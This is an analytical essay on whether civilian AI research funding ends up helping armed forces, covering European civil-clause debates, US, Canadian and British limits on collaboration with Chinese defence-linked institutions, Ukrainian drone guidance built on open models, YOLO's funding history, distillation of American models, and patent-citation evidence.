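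No one listed in the table can achieve the no-benefit aim, though the Forum sometimes pursues it. The Forum calls on scientists to work to ensure that publicly funded results are used only for peaceful ends, but it also wants all results to be openly available, which would let militaries use them too.

The Guild, another association of research universities, wants the next programme to be "civilian by default" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research not just 'instrument of industrial policy', EU warned*), with a limited opening for dual use. It would aim dual-use calls mainly at technology closer to use and keep restrictions on basic research minimal, according to ERA Portal Austria's *The Guild urges safeguards as FP10 opens to dual-use research* (2026). CESAER similarly proposes a scale of "defence-proximity" on which restrictions tighten as work comes closer to integration into the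 armed forces. It also welcomes spin-ins from civil research and wants more universities to join the European Defence Fund. It argues for separate programmes because merging them would slow both kinds of research, not because separation would keep knowledge from armies.

Even the associations' joint demands stop well short of a civilian-only rule. Their amendments delete support for defence start-ups from the Commission's draft. The associations note that the draft lacks the old civil-only clause and warn that it makes dual-use work possible without explaining how that work would run, but they propose no wording to restore the clause. According to CESAER's *Shared vision, unified voice* (2025), the seven associations represent more than 900 universities and research institutes, so their demands are probably as much as most of the sector could agree on.

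Christian Ehler, the German conservative who leads the European Parliament's negotiations on the programme, holds a similar middle position. He told Science Business that Horizon should not be "militarised" and that the European Defence Fund should pay for most defence work, but he would not exclude research that merely has dual-use potential. He would also limit cooperation to countries that share the EU's democratic values. The Forum rejects that condition because it wants science open to all countries and expects that dividing them by political values would produce mistrust and another arms race.

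## The case for barriers against particular armed forces

Ehler would add a condition on partners to a mostly civilian programme, whereas the debate in Washington is almost entirely about partners. The politicians who lead that debate want American research to strengthen American forces, and object only when it also strengthens a rival's. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), said in a press release that "Americans' tax dollars should never subsidize China's military ambitions" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

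Barriers against particular armed forces depend on who the research partners are, so nobody has to decide whether a method for finding vehicles in photographs is civilian or military. That question troubles supporters of civilian-only funding. But supporters of these barriers have to show that a rival's army gains more from working with American researchers than from reading their papers, and that ending the joint work hurts the rival more than it hurts American science.

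Supporters of these barriers argue that China is a special case. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* (September 2025) accepts that scientific openness matters but holds that it depends on trust and reciprocity, which China does not offer. For example, China restricts foreign access to its largest database of academic papers, while its researchers read American ones freely. Its policy of military-civil fusion aims to combine civilian and defence research. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, which Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) wrote for the Center for Research Security & Integrity (CRSI), an American non-profit, argues that anyone who works with an official Chinese defence laboratory must assume it will look for military uses in everything, even renewable energy.

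### What American researchers may share

US policy on open research dates from the Cold War, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. In 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, as opposed to industrial development or proprietary work. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires the government to control them, it should classify them rather than create a middle category of research that is unclassified but still restricted.

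Export controls make the same distinction. A company needs a licence to send certain technologies abroad, or to share them with certain foreign nationals inside the United States. The rules exempt published information and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The exemption does not cover equipment, so a laboratory that ships a controlled chip to a colleague abroad still needs a licence. A university can also lose the exemption by letting a sponsor veto publication.

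For joint research, the exemption from export controls matters more than the controls themselves. Beihang University, which has close ties to the Chinese military, has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since 2001. The list restricts what American companies may send to an institution, but it did not stop an American professor from writing a paper with someone at Beihang. In September 2025, the Associated Press noted in a story carried by Arab News that federal law did not prohibit research with institutions on such lists.

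### What research security adds

Research-security rules leave NSDD-189 in place and attach conditions to grants instead. The first Trump administration established this approach in a January 2021 presidential memorandum, and the Biden administration expanded on it.

The mildest condition is disclosure. Applicants tell the funder about foreign posts, foreign money and membership of foreign talent programmes, which pay researchers to bring their expertise to another country. The next is screening. The Pentagon rates applicants against a table of risk factors, some of which rule out a grant while others only count against it. In 2025, filing a Chinese patent on a US-funded invention still only counted against an applicant, which the Select Committee on the CCP thought absurd. The committee also found that the Pentagon did not check on projects after awarding the money. This is a serious gap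 because researchers often find new co-authors partway through a grant.

The strictest condition is a list of barred partners. Since the defence act for 2025, the Pentagon may not fund research with institutions on its "1286 list", named after a section of an earlier act. Its separate "1260H" list covers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), a Pentagon memo of 9 December 2025 barred those companies from fundamental research awards and ordered a shared repository of risk reviews.

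In 2026 the barriers spread to civilian funding. The National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of American computer science, had judged collaborations with listed institutions case by case. In July it announced that its money could no longer pay for any, according to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026). The ban also covers the institutions' employees. Meanwhile, the Pentagon added some of China's most prominent universities to its blacklist, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. In October the Pentagon announced that these reviews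 had ended more than 80 collaborations.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a White House proposal published in May, goes much further. It would rewrite the rules for all federal grants, and one clause would forbid the use of federal money for collaboration "with a covered foreign country or covered foreign entity", as quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework* (2026). The clause is modeled on the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 law that stops NASA from working bilaterally with China unless Congress agrees. Such a rule would exclude partners based on their country, whether or not they had ties to an army.

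Congress has barred the White House from finishing the proposed rule until 11 December 2026, through a stopgap budget law signed on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Scientific societies are lobbying to extend the block, including the American Institute of Biological Sciences in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026).

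Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act of 2025 would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with Chinese institutions that pose a security risk, so a professor could lose every grant over one paper that involved no federal money. The bill passed the House but did not make it into the annual defence act, after scientists called it too broad, according to an Associated Press story in the Taipei Times. His newer SIRA Act would only stop federal money from supporting the collaborations themselves, which is much closer to what the NSF now does.

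Canada's rule depends on both the research partner and the subject. Since May 2024 its federal research councils have refused grants to projects that aim to advance a technology on a sensitive list, which includes AI, if anyone on the project is currently affiliated with, or paid by, one of about a hundred named institutions. Most of these are in China, and the rest are in Iran and Russia. The rule does not cover projects that only use a listed technology. The flood group can therefore include a colleague from a named institution if it runs an existing detector over new photographs, but not if it develops a new way of finding objects in photographs.

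The United Kingdom screens foreign researchers and postgraduate students through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Those from most countries need a certificate before they can come to work on sensitive subjects, including AI. Foreign Office officials assess whether the knowledge could help with weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional arms. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and some other friendly countries are exempt. The Guardian reported that officials rejected 1,104 people under the scheme in 2022, up from 128 in 2020, though the government had extended it from students to researchers in between.

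| Rule | What officials judge | What they can refuse | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NSF, since July 2026 | Whether the work involves a listed institution or its staff | Federal money for that work | Joint papers paid for in other ways; unlisted partners |
| Canada, since May 2024 | The subject and the researchers' current ties | The grant | Projects that only use existing technology |
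| UK approval scheme | A person's nationality, subject and background | The certificate needed to come | Working together from a distance |

### Counting the papers

The evidence for the American barriers comes mostly from counts of joint papers. Investigators search a database for papers that acknowledge US funding and have a co-author at a Chinese institution, then check, often in Chinese-language sources, whether that institution does defence work.

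The Select Committee on the CCP found about 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers published between June 2023 and June 2025, of which more than 700 had co-authors in what it calls China's defence research and industrial base. In *Containment Breach*, its December 2025 report on the Energy Department, the committee counted about 4,350 papers from the same two years, roughly 2,200 of them with defence-linked partners. Stoff and colleagues used a narrower test, counting only laboratories that China itself designates as defence laboratories. They found 45 of these on 1,793 papers with American co-authors between January 2019 and July 2025. Only 313 of those papers credit US federal funding.

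These counts show that the collaborations are common. A few cases are also hard to defend. According to the committee, a Duke University professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research set up a joint laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, a leading Chinese defence university, to study very fast flight. Two of the professor's former visitors from that university later ran Chinese defence projects. It is difficult to see why the American government should pay for that expertise.

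None of the headline figures is specific to AI, so they are much weaker evidence about it. Stoff and colleagues list AI as one of six fields in a sample of the funded papers, but the laboratories that appear most often in their data study metals, welding and other materials. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes 19 cases of Pentagon-funded work with defence-linked partners. Three concern methods close to AI (decision-making under uncertainty, robot swarms and the search for moving targets), and a fourth, on neural mechanisms, might count. The others are mainly about alloys, lasers, semiconductors and explosions. The committee picked these cases to make a point, so the proportion is only a hint that the strongest evidence for barriers comes from other fields.

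The decision-making case also shows that a shared subject can mean little. The US Navy was funding research on planning missions for swarms of autonomous machines, and researchers in Texas and Arizona wrote a paper with colleagues at Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The committee stresses that the paper relies on Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choices when outcomes are uncertain and have military uses. But the model dates from the 1950s and is standard textbook material. The committee doesn't establish what, if anything, the Chinese co-authors learned beyond it, which is the question that matters.

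"Defence-linked" is also a broad label, which the committee applies to any university that China's defence industry agency helps to run. Stoff and colleagues count at least 58 such civilian universities, including large general ones such as Shanghai Jiao Tong. A co-author at one of them may work near a weapons project or may never have met anyone who works on one.

The three reports are also not independent of one another. The committee thanks Stoff and Eads for data, and its senior investigator, Sava, is the third CRSI author. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but the reports' agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

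The CRSI study reports in an appendix that it found 52,703 papers that the same 45 laboratories published between 2019 and July 2025. Of these, 1,793 (3.4%) have American co-authors and 313 (0.6%) credit federal money. Some American contributions may have mattered far more than their small share of papers, and the study left out joint papers with more than 15 authors. Still, these laboratories do most of their work without Americans.

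### Counting the money

The dollar totals are much less reliable than the counts. In September 2025 the Select Committee on the CCP announced its findings under the headline "Billions in Taxpayer Money Used to Fund Chinese Military Apparatus". The announcement, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives a total of more than $2.5 billion. The Associated Press described the same sum as the value of some 700 grants that funded the 1,400 papers. Either way, the figure covers all the papers, including the half with no defence-linked partner. It is also a total of American research grants, and does not show that any of the money reached a Chinese laboratory.

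Stoff and colleagues explain their method more fully. They added up the value of the grants named in the 313 papers, which came to $943.5 million. Nearly 72% of that came from the NSF, so this study bears most directly on civilian funding. But many of the NSF awards pay for large centres that support many universities for years.

Two hypothetical grants show how this affects a total. An AI centre receives $20 million and produces 200 papers, two with a co-author at a Chinese defence laboratory. A small group receives $300,000 and produces three papers, one with such a co-author.

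- Counting whole grants gives $20 million + $300,000 = $20.3 million.
- Counting each grant in proportion to its joint papers gives $20 million × 2/200 + $300,000 × 1/3 = $200,000 + $100,000 = $300,000.

The first total is 68 times the second, and nearly all of the difference comes from the centre, where joint work was rare. If a grant of size G produces n papers, j of them joint, the second method counts G × j/n. This is only an approximation, because papers do not all cost the same, but it is much closer than the first method to what the joint work cost.

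The real data show signs of the same effect. The NSF total comes to $3.9 million for each paper that credits the agency, and the Army total to about $240,000. An NSF paper with a Chinese partner is unlikely to cost sixteen times as much as an Army one, and the gap arises because the NSF gives bigger awards.

Stoff and colleagues knew about the problem. They left out $247 billion in contracts to run Energy Department laboratories, because including them would be misleading, and a fellowship programme worth about $69 million that a single paper had credited. By the same reasoning, they should have left out the NSF centres, or at least counted only part of their funding. They argue instead that their total of $943.5 million is too low, since some papers name no grant and some grants have no public record. It is too low as a total for the grants they were trying to find, but it is not an estimate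 of what the government spent on joint work. FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington that favours barriers, treated it as one when summarising the study, writing that the government had "funneled nearly $1 billion toward research involving Chinese defense-linked entities".

Totals vary with the definition used. An April 2025 report from Parallax Advanced Research, where Eads works, put the Pentagon funding that had benefited the Chinese military at $48 million or more, according to The Washington Times (2025). That is about a fiftieth of the committee's figure for a similar question. Supporters of barriers worry mainly about the transfer of know-how, which none of these sums measures. A professor can share a valuable technique in conversation without any public spending, and the Chinese side may learn nothing from a joint paper produced by a $20 million centre.

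### "Publicly available, and entirely unclassified"

Carnegie Science, a research institution in Washington, employs a geophysicist whose work on nitrogen under high pressure is one of the committee's main examples. The scientist held a post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences for nine years and led a team there. Chinese sources later linked the research to powerful explosives. Carnegie replied that the work was fundamental, public and unclassified research in planetary science, and that the money came from an NSF programme for instruments, not from the Pentagon.

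This summarises NSDD-189, and it is a good defence against the charge of breaking rules. Stoff and colleagues themselves say they do not accuse any American institution of illegal activity. It is a weaker answer to the worry about know-how. Publication shows that the results were open to everyone, but not that a team in Hefei learned only what was in the papers. A scientist who spends years leading a team teaches it a great deal that never appears in print.

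The committee has better evidence on this point than its totals. It obtained a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about a 12-year partnership between an American professor and a Chinese institution. The document credits the partnership with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons and "continuously narrow the technology gap with more advanced countries". Institutions tend to exaggerate when they praise a partnership, so this is not proof, but it suggests that the professor contributed something.

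Universities have a stronger objection when a rule covers a whole country. Steven Kivelson, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, accepts that the government should protect some research from theft but calls security a "nonissue" for most university science. Stanford forbids classified research on campus. In China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), Kivelson says that Chinese groups lead the world in making and measuring many quantum materials, and that an American theorist needs to talk to them to understand the details of their experiments. The argument about know-how applies here too, because if papers leave out what matters, an American who can only read Chinese papers also loses something.

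### What the barriers have cost

The best measurements come from an earlier campaign. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a series of prosecutions over trade secrets and undisclosed ties to China, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began investigating grant holders' links with China. The Justice Department ended the initiative in 2022.

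Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China with those whose foreign colleagues were elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, the first group fell behind, more in the impact of their papers than in the number. The gap was wider in fields with more NIH money and more Chinese collaboration. The comparison is sensible because anything that hurt international science in general should have affected both groups, but it cannot fully separate the investigations from other things that made working with China harder, such as pandemic border closures.

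The Chinese side lost as well. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before 2018 afterwards published lower-quality papers with weaker co-authors than colleagues who had not. The effect was strongest for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. This is the best evidence that Chinese researchers gain something from joint work that they cannot get by reading, and so that a barrier can deprive them of it. But the study covers Chinese science in general, not defence laboratories, and the researchers who lost American partners moved towards more basic research, which is not the work closest to weapons.

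Nobody has measured the two losses on the same scale, so it remains unclear which country lost more. The United States also risks losing scientists. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 42% were afraid to do research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The most worried scientists were probably more likely to answer the online survey, and not everyone who thinks about leaving does so, but the study also found a steady rise in the number who moved back to China. Scientists who move there take with them the know-how that a ban on joint papers was meant to protect.

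These studies measure fear of investigation more than the effect of lists, and the lists may do less harm. A published list tells a researcher in advance which partners are off limits, whereas a prosecutor can object to a visiting post years later. The bans of 2026 are too recent for publication counts to show whether lists do less harm. The proposed rule covering whole countries would bring back much of the uncertainty. The American Association for the Advancement of Science complains that the rule relies on vague and undefined terms.

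### What a ban on joint papers can stop

If the flood group worked with a co-author at Beihang, the co-author would see its unreleased photographs, pick up its tacit knowledge, learn what it plans to try next, and perhaps get an account on its computers. A ban on the collaboration would stop all of that. The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories provide the same kind of access on a larger scale. According to the Select Committee on the CCP, they employed or hosted nearly 2,000 Chinese researchers and contractors in 2025, who could use equipment, computing power and unpublished data that few other places have.

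No partner test stops Beihang from using whatever the group publishes, and Chinese military researchers do build on open American models. In much of AI, the paper, code and model together give another laboratory most of what it needs. Metallurgy is different because making an alloy well depends on furnaces and skilled workers. The barriers therefore probably work best in the fields where the committee found its worst cases, and less well in AI, except for work that needs very large computers or unpublished data.

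Partners can also be hard to identify. Only two of the 45 defence laboratories use the word "defence" in any English version of their names. For the one that publishes most with Americans, at Central South University, Stoff and colleagues found a single Chinese-language source that calls it a defence laboratory, and they inferred the rest from its work and its visitors. A university office with no Chinese speakers would have missed that source. Disclosure and training seem to have made little difference so far, since joint papers with these laboratories fell only modestly in 2024 and held steady in early 2025, though some of those papers will have reported work from years before.

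A listed laboratory can then turn to other partners. The four laboratories that work most with Americans also publish with researchers in NATO countries and other close allies. If an allied group takes the American group's place, a ban, like a civil clause, causes little delay. Governments can do more about this than universities, because allied funders could adopt the same list. So far the American, Canadian and British rules differ even in what is assessed.

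## What armed forces gain from open papers, code and models

Civil clauses, purpose tests and bans on joint papers all leave published work open to every reader. Conditions on research grants hardly matter if papers, code and model weights alone give an army most of a capability, because the army can wait for publication. If published work provides only a small part, it matters who helps with the rest. Ukraine is the best place to check, because companies there have turned free computer-vision models into weapons and told outsiders roughly how they did it.

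### From a free model to a guided drone

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The most relevant systems here take over at the end of an attack. A pilot flies a small explosive drone towards the front, finds a target and flips a switch. The software then steers the drone by itself for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, even if jamming has cut the radio link.

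Bondar estimates that this software raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the success rate, or about 8 at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. That fits Bondar's other figures of eight or nine drones per target without the software and one or two with it. These numbers come from people who build or use the systems, not from controlled trials. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots. They already succeed 30–50% of the time, so the software roughly doubles their rate.

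Most of the AI software for Ukraine's drones is built on free models that anyone can download, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). Starting from these models let the Ukrainians skip some of the slowest and most expensive parts of AI development. One company, ZIR System, also uses the free autopilot program ArduPilot.

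The first large task is collecting and labelling data. In 2022 a volunteer team called Avengers, which later became part of the defence ministry, collected footage from cameras along main roads and trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in it. After the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, their vehicles no longer moved freely along the roads, and the models became much less useful. The team had to begin again with drone footage, which shows vehicles from other angles, at other sizes and often in poor quality. Volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling by hand, following common standards that the team wrote. Even a large collection covers only some needs. A Ukrainian drone specialist told CEPA, another Washington think tank, that a company trying to intercept Shahed attack drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds and has no use for pictures of tanks.

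Testing needs separate data, so the Avengers team built a second set of images, with no overlap with the first, to measure how often a model is wrong. It shows the same tank, for example, in other colours, hidden in bushes, under camouflage and behind an anti-drone net. Both armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage, so engineers have to retrain and retest the models regularly. The Institute for the Study of War also finds that people need to adjust drone models to new conditions.

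Fitting the software to a drone is fiddly, but the parts are cheap. ZIR's module is the size of a bar of soap, yet adapting it to each new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month of manual work. Another company, The Fourth Law, sells a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. Operators learn the automatic functions in half an hour to a day, because the software replaces flying skills that used to take far longer to learn.

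| Step | Free or cheap | Costly |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, code and weights | The method and a trained model | Engineers who can choose and modify a model |
| Adaptation to military data | Footage from social media | Collecting and labelling battlefield images, repeatedly |
| Testing | Public tests on everyday objects | Images of camouflaged and disguised targets |
| Integration | Free autopilot software, modules from $50 | Weeks of adjustment for each type of drone |
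| Training users | Half an hour to a day per operator | Little |
| Procurement | Nothing | Buying enough drones to matter |

Although free models were available to everyone in 2024, Ukraine ordered only about 10,000 drones confirmed to have AI guidance that year, out of nearly 2 million, or 0.5%. Bondar warns that the true number may be much higher, and estimates that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance.

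Ukraine guards its training data and finished software, which are expensive to produce. Companies can train their models on the defence ministry's images only on government computers, and they encrypt the finished software before it goes into a drone. Bondar reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware in weeks but takes far longer to copy encrypted software. In March 2026 the defence minister offered allies access to the data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026), and in August the ministry gave Ukrainian companies access to its training platform (OECD, *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones*, 2026). *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the millions of videos as leverage over other countries. The videos would give Ukraine no leverage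 if free models already provided the same capability, so this is good evidence that those models leave out much of what the videos can teach.

How much of an obstacle this is depends on the army. ZIR trained its software on openly available data, and the company says it recognises infantry, tanks and artillery and locks on from a kilometre away, so secret data help but are not essential. This kind of guidance still did not work on small, cheap drones in early 2024, but it was appearing at the front by that autumn, although Ukraine had been collecting and labelling images since 2022. Ukraine, under bombardment and with an economy about the size of Iraq's, did this with companies, volunteers and soldiers, apparently without much help from the researchers who had written the original papers. For vision on small drones, publication provides only part of the capability, but an army with enough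 engineers and an urgent need can supply the rest itself.

### Who paid for YOLO

The best-known free object detector is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". Many earlier detectors first picked out regions of a picture that might contain something, then classified each one. YOLO runs a single neural network over the whole picture once and predicts the outlines and labels of all the objects together. In *You Only Look Once* (2015), Joseph Redmon and three colleagues reported that it processed 45 pictures a second and scored 63 out of 100 for accuracy. The most accurate rival scored 73 but processed only seven pictures a second. Of the two, only YOLO was fast enough for real-time video, which means 30 or more pictures a second.

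A reviewer applying a purpose test would have had no reason to object to YOLO, which was tested on photographs of cats, trains and bottles, and on people in Picasso's paintings. But its funding was only partly civilian. The paper that introduced YOLO acknowledges support from the NSF, the US Office of Naval Research and a private award named after Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. YOLO is therefore a poor example of civilian money leaking to an army, though people sometimes use it as one.

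*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) ends by asking what people will do with object detectors and points out that the military is one of the main funders of vision research. A footnote discloses that the Office of Naval Research and Google funded the author's work. In February 2020 Redmon gave up computer vision, writing on Twitter that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore" (The Decoder, *Well-known AI researcher quits*). The announcement came during an argument about whether authors should have to discuss the wider effects of their work in papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Synced, *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*, 2020).

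Two months later other researchers released YOLOv4, which Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020) described as twice as fast as a comparable detector. One of them worked at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, so civilian public money was again involved. Nobody knows what Redmon would have built by then, but there is little sign that his refusal caused any delay. An inventor's refusal ought to matter more than anyone else's, but in a crowded field with open code, Redmon's seems to have had almost no effect.

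YOLO's documented military uses are more modest than its reputation. Researchers have trained later versions to find explosive ordnance in drone images and to spot small drones that might threaten troops. Intel offers developers a kit for analysing drone video that runs a recent version, YOLO11s, as released (Intel, *AI Model — YOLO11s*). That model recognises 80 everyday categories, such as people, cars and trucks, and would need retraining to tell an armoured vehicle from a truck.

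This evidence does not show that any fielded weapon uses YOLO. Some Ukrainian drones probably carry a descendant of it, since their makers look for small, fast, free detectors, but a manufacturer has little reason to name the model it started from. The first YOLO also struggled with small objects, and scored 8 to 10% below its rivals on categories such as bottles and sheep. Armies most need help with small objects, and the Avengers team concentrates on finding them in blurred footage. Later versions of YOLO improved, partly through the work of researchers with no military aim. YOLO's code had been public for about nine years when guided drones of the Ukrainian kind began to work, but most of that delay was probably a wait for cheap chips and for a war that created demand.

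### Learning from models that nobody published

An army can also learn from a model whose owner publishes neither its code nor its weights. In distillation, developers ask a strong "teacher" model many questions and train a smaller "student" model on the answers. The student imitates some of the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the cost. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that used the outputs of American commercial models.

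*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes many such papers. It was written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that studies China. In one paper, members of a Chinese military unit, possibly from the Rocket Force, distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. They found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the smaller models' summaries and GPT-3.5's. In another, researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police had an OpenAI model answer each question eight times, corrected the weaker answers by hand and used the results to greatly improve their own model.

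These cases show military researchers getting real technical help from American models. They are much weaker evidence about weapons, since summarising code is a long way from using AI in battle. Some of Cheung's other examples fit badly. One is a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China, presented as work on hiding the traces of copying. Its title concerns a "backdoor attack" in federated learning, which means planting a hidden flaw in a model that several parties train together. That is a different problem from copying an American model.

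Cheung expects the published papers to understate what Chinese laboratories can do, because publication takes one to two years and the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Even so, Cheung calls distillation's role in Chinese AI "not decisive". Kyle Chan agreed in written testimony to the Select Committee on the CCP, arguing that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories also make genuine innovations of their own.

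For research funding, who built the teacher models matters more than how good the student models are. OpenAI and Anthropic built the American models in these cases with private money, so conditions on a research council's grants could not have applied to them. A rule against publishing weights would have made no difference either, because the companies had not published any. Unlike research funders, the companies can watch for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, close those accounts and warn one another.

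Armed forces can use companies' open-weight models without distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. American forces and defence contractors have shown considerable interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, according to a note accompanying CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026), and Chinese military researchers built on Meta's Llama despite a licence that forbade it. Language models also shorten the path in the table above, since a staff officer can ask one to summarise a report without any new labelled images. Using one to guide a drone or run a command post would still require the later steps.

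### What patent citations can count

Armed forces do not publish lists of what they download, so researchers mostly use patents to measure what they gain from open work. Patents cite earlier work relevant to the invention, and anyone can trace those citations to papers and their funders.

The study by Pratyusha Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues, published in Nature in 2025, is the largest of this kind in computer vision. It covers papers from one leading conference between 1990 and 2020 and patents that cite them. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. A sample of that size is accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is too small an error to change the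 main result. The study also found that papers often call people "objects", which obscures the purpose of the work. A grant reviewer who looked only for military or police vocabulary would miss much of it.

The study is less informative about armies because surveillance includes commercial and police uses. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and the conference also grew enormously over the same decades. The results do not separate public from private research. Microsoft's papers led to the most surveillance patents, followed by those of Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works.

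According to a summary by ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, Lee Fleming and colleagues found in Science that 28.2% of patents in 2017 relied on government-funded research, up from about 20% in 1997. They counted a patent if the government had funded it or if it cited government patents or papers. Since more than a quarter of all patents qualify, it would be surprising if military ones did not. A simple count cannot show whether military patents rely on public science more than others do, which is the more useful question.

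CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* reports that between 2000 and 2022, 7,745 patents from the Pentagon's prime contractors cited NSF-funded research. This figure does not show how much civilian science ends up in weapons, because the contractors include IBM, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, which together account for about 1,270 of the patents, as well as Apple and Medtronic, a maker of medical devices. A patent on a heart implant can therefore count as a defence contractor's patent. Nobody can say whether 7,745 is a lot without knowing how many patents these companies filed in total.

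Some research has both civilian and military funding before any result leaves the laboratory, as YOLO did. In 2024, 1,077 US patents credited NSF money, and 151 of them (14%) also credited the Pentagon, according to FedInvent's *National Science Foundation 2024*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Pentagon-funded papers may have no authors who work at the Pentagon, so a count based on authors' employers will treat them as civilian.

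A citation is good evidence that a patent and a paper share a subject. It is weaker evidence that the inventors learned something from the paper, because lawyers and patent examiners add citations to mark out what was already known. It doesn't show whether anyone built the invention, tested it under jamming or bought it in quantity, which is where the Ukrainian companies spent their effort. Patent counts therefore include many inventions with no military use, and they miss much military use because it leads to no patent. This makes them weak evidence of whether much or little civilian research reaches the military, so the finding by Schmid, Riebe and Reuter that little AI passes between civilian and defence patents in Europe is also uncertain.

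### Which way the money pushes

Economists who study spillovers between defence and civilian research mostly measure those from defence to civilian research, the opposite of the direction at issue here. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that when government research spending in an industry or company rises by 10%, private research spending there rises by 5 to 6%. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would produce the same pattern without any effect. The version published in 2025 addresses this by using changes in predicted defence research spending, which depend more on politics and threats than on an industry's prospects.

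This is strong evidence that public money, and defence money in particular, draws in private research. But it measures spending, not how much a civilian grant helps an army. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) also starts from the military side, using patents filed by defence organisations. It found no significant difference in how fast military and other technology spread, after accounting for other known influences. If military inventions spread about as readily as others, technology can pass from military to civilian use, but that does not show that civilian research passes into military use as easily.

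The most relevant evidence comes from a period when the Pentagon cut its funding for university research. Between 1945 and 1970 it was one of the largest funders of that research in America. Political pressure then reduced its spending there by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and the money never fully returned. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found that young scientists who had Pentagon money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. In the fields that had depended most on the Pentagon, defence patents that drew on science rose at first, but in the long run they declined and fewer people with doctorates went to work for defence companies.

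Throughout those years, defence companies could read everything that universities published. If reading had been enough, the loss of the universities' money and staff should have hurt them less. This evidence is imperfect because the cuts also reduced the number of papers and doctorates, leaving the companies with less to read as well as fewer people to hire. But the pattern fits the Ukrainian case, where engineers and data were scarce. It also suggests that an army loses something when it stops paying for university research, even if the loss takes a decade or more to appear.

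### How much of it is public

Companies now build the leading AI models, and public funders have little say over them, which limits what conditions on civilian grants can achieve. An army that wants a strong language model will get one from a company. Even if every research council in Europe and America banned military use of the work it funds, the supply of such models would barely change.

Public money pays for much of the training of people whom companies later hire, and for basic methods years before anyone sells them. CSIS, a think tank that favours a larger NSF budget, argues that NSF research often appears in defence programmes decades later. It adds that Nvidia learned early what machine learning would require of its chips by working with university researchers, most of whom had NSF grants. Public money also pays for shared data. The first YOLO paper tested its object detector on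 labelled photographs from a European network of laboratories, which the EU's civilian research programme had funded. The photographs were not collected for military use, and nobody could have said in advance which weapons they would help.

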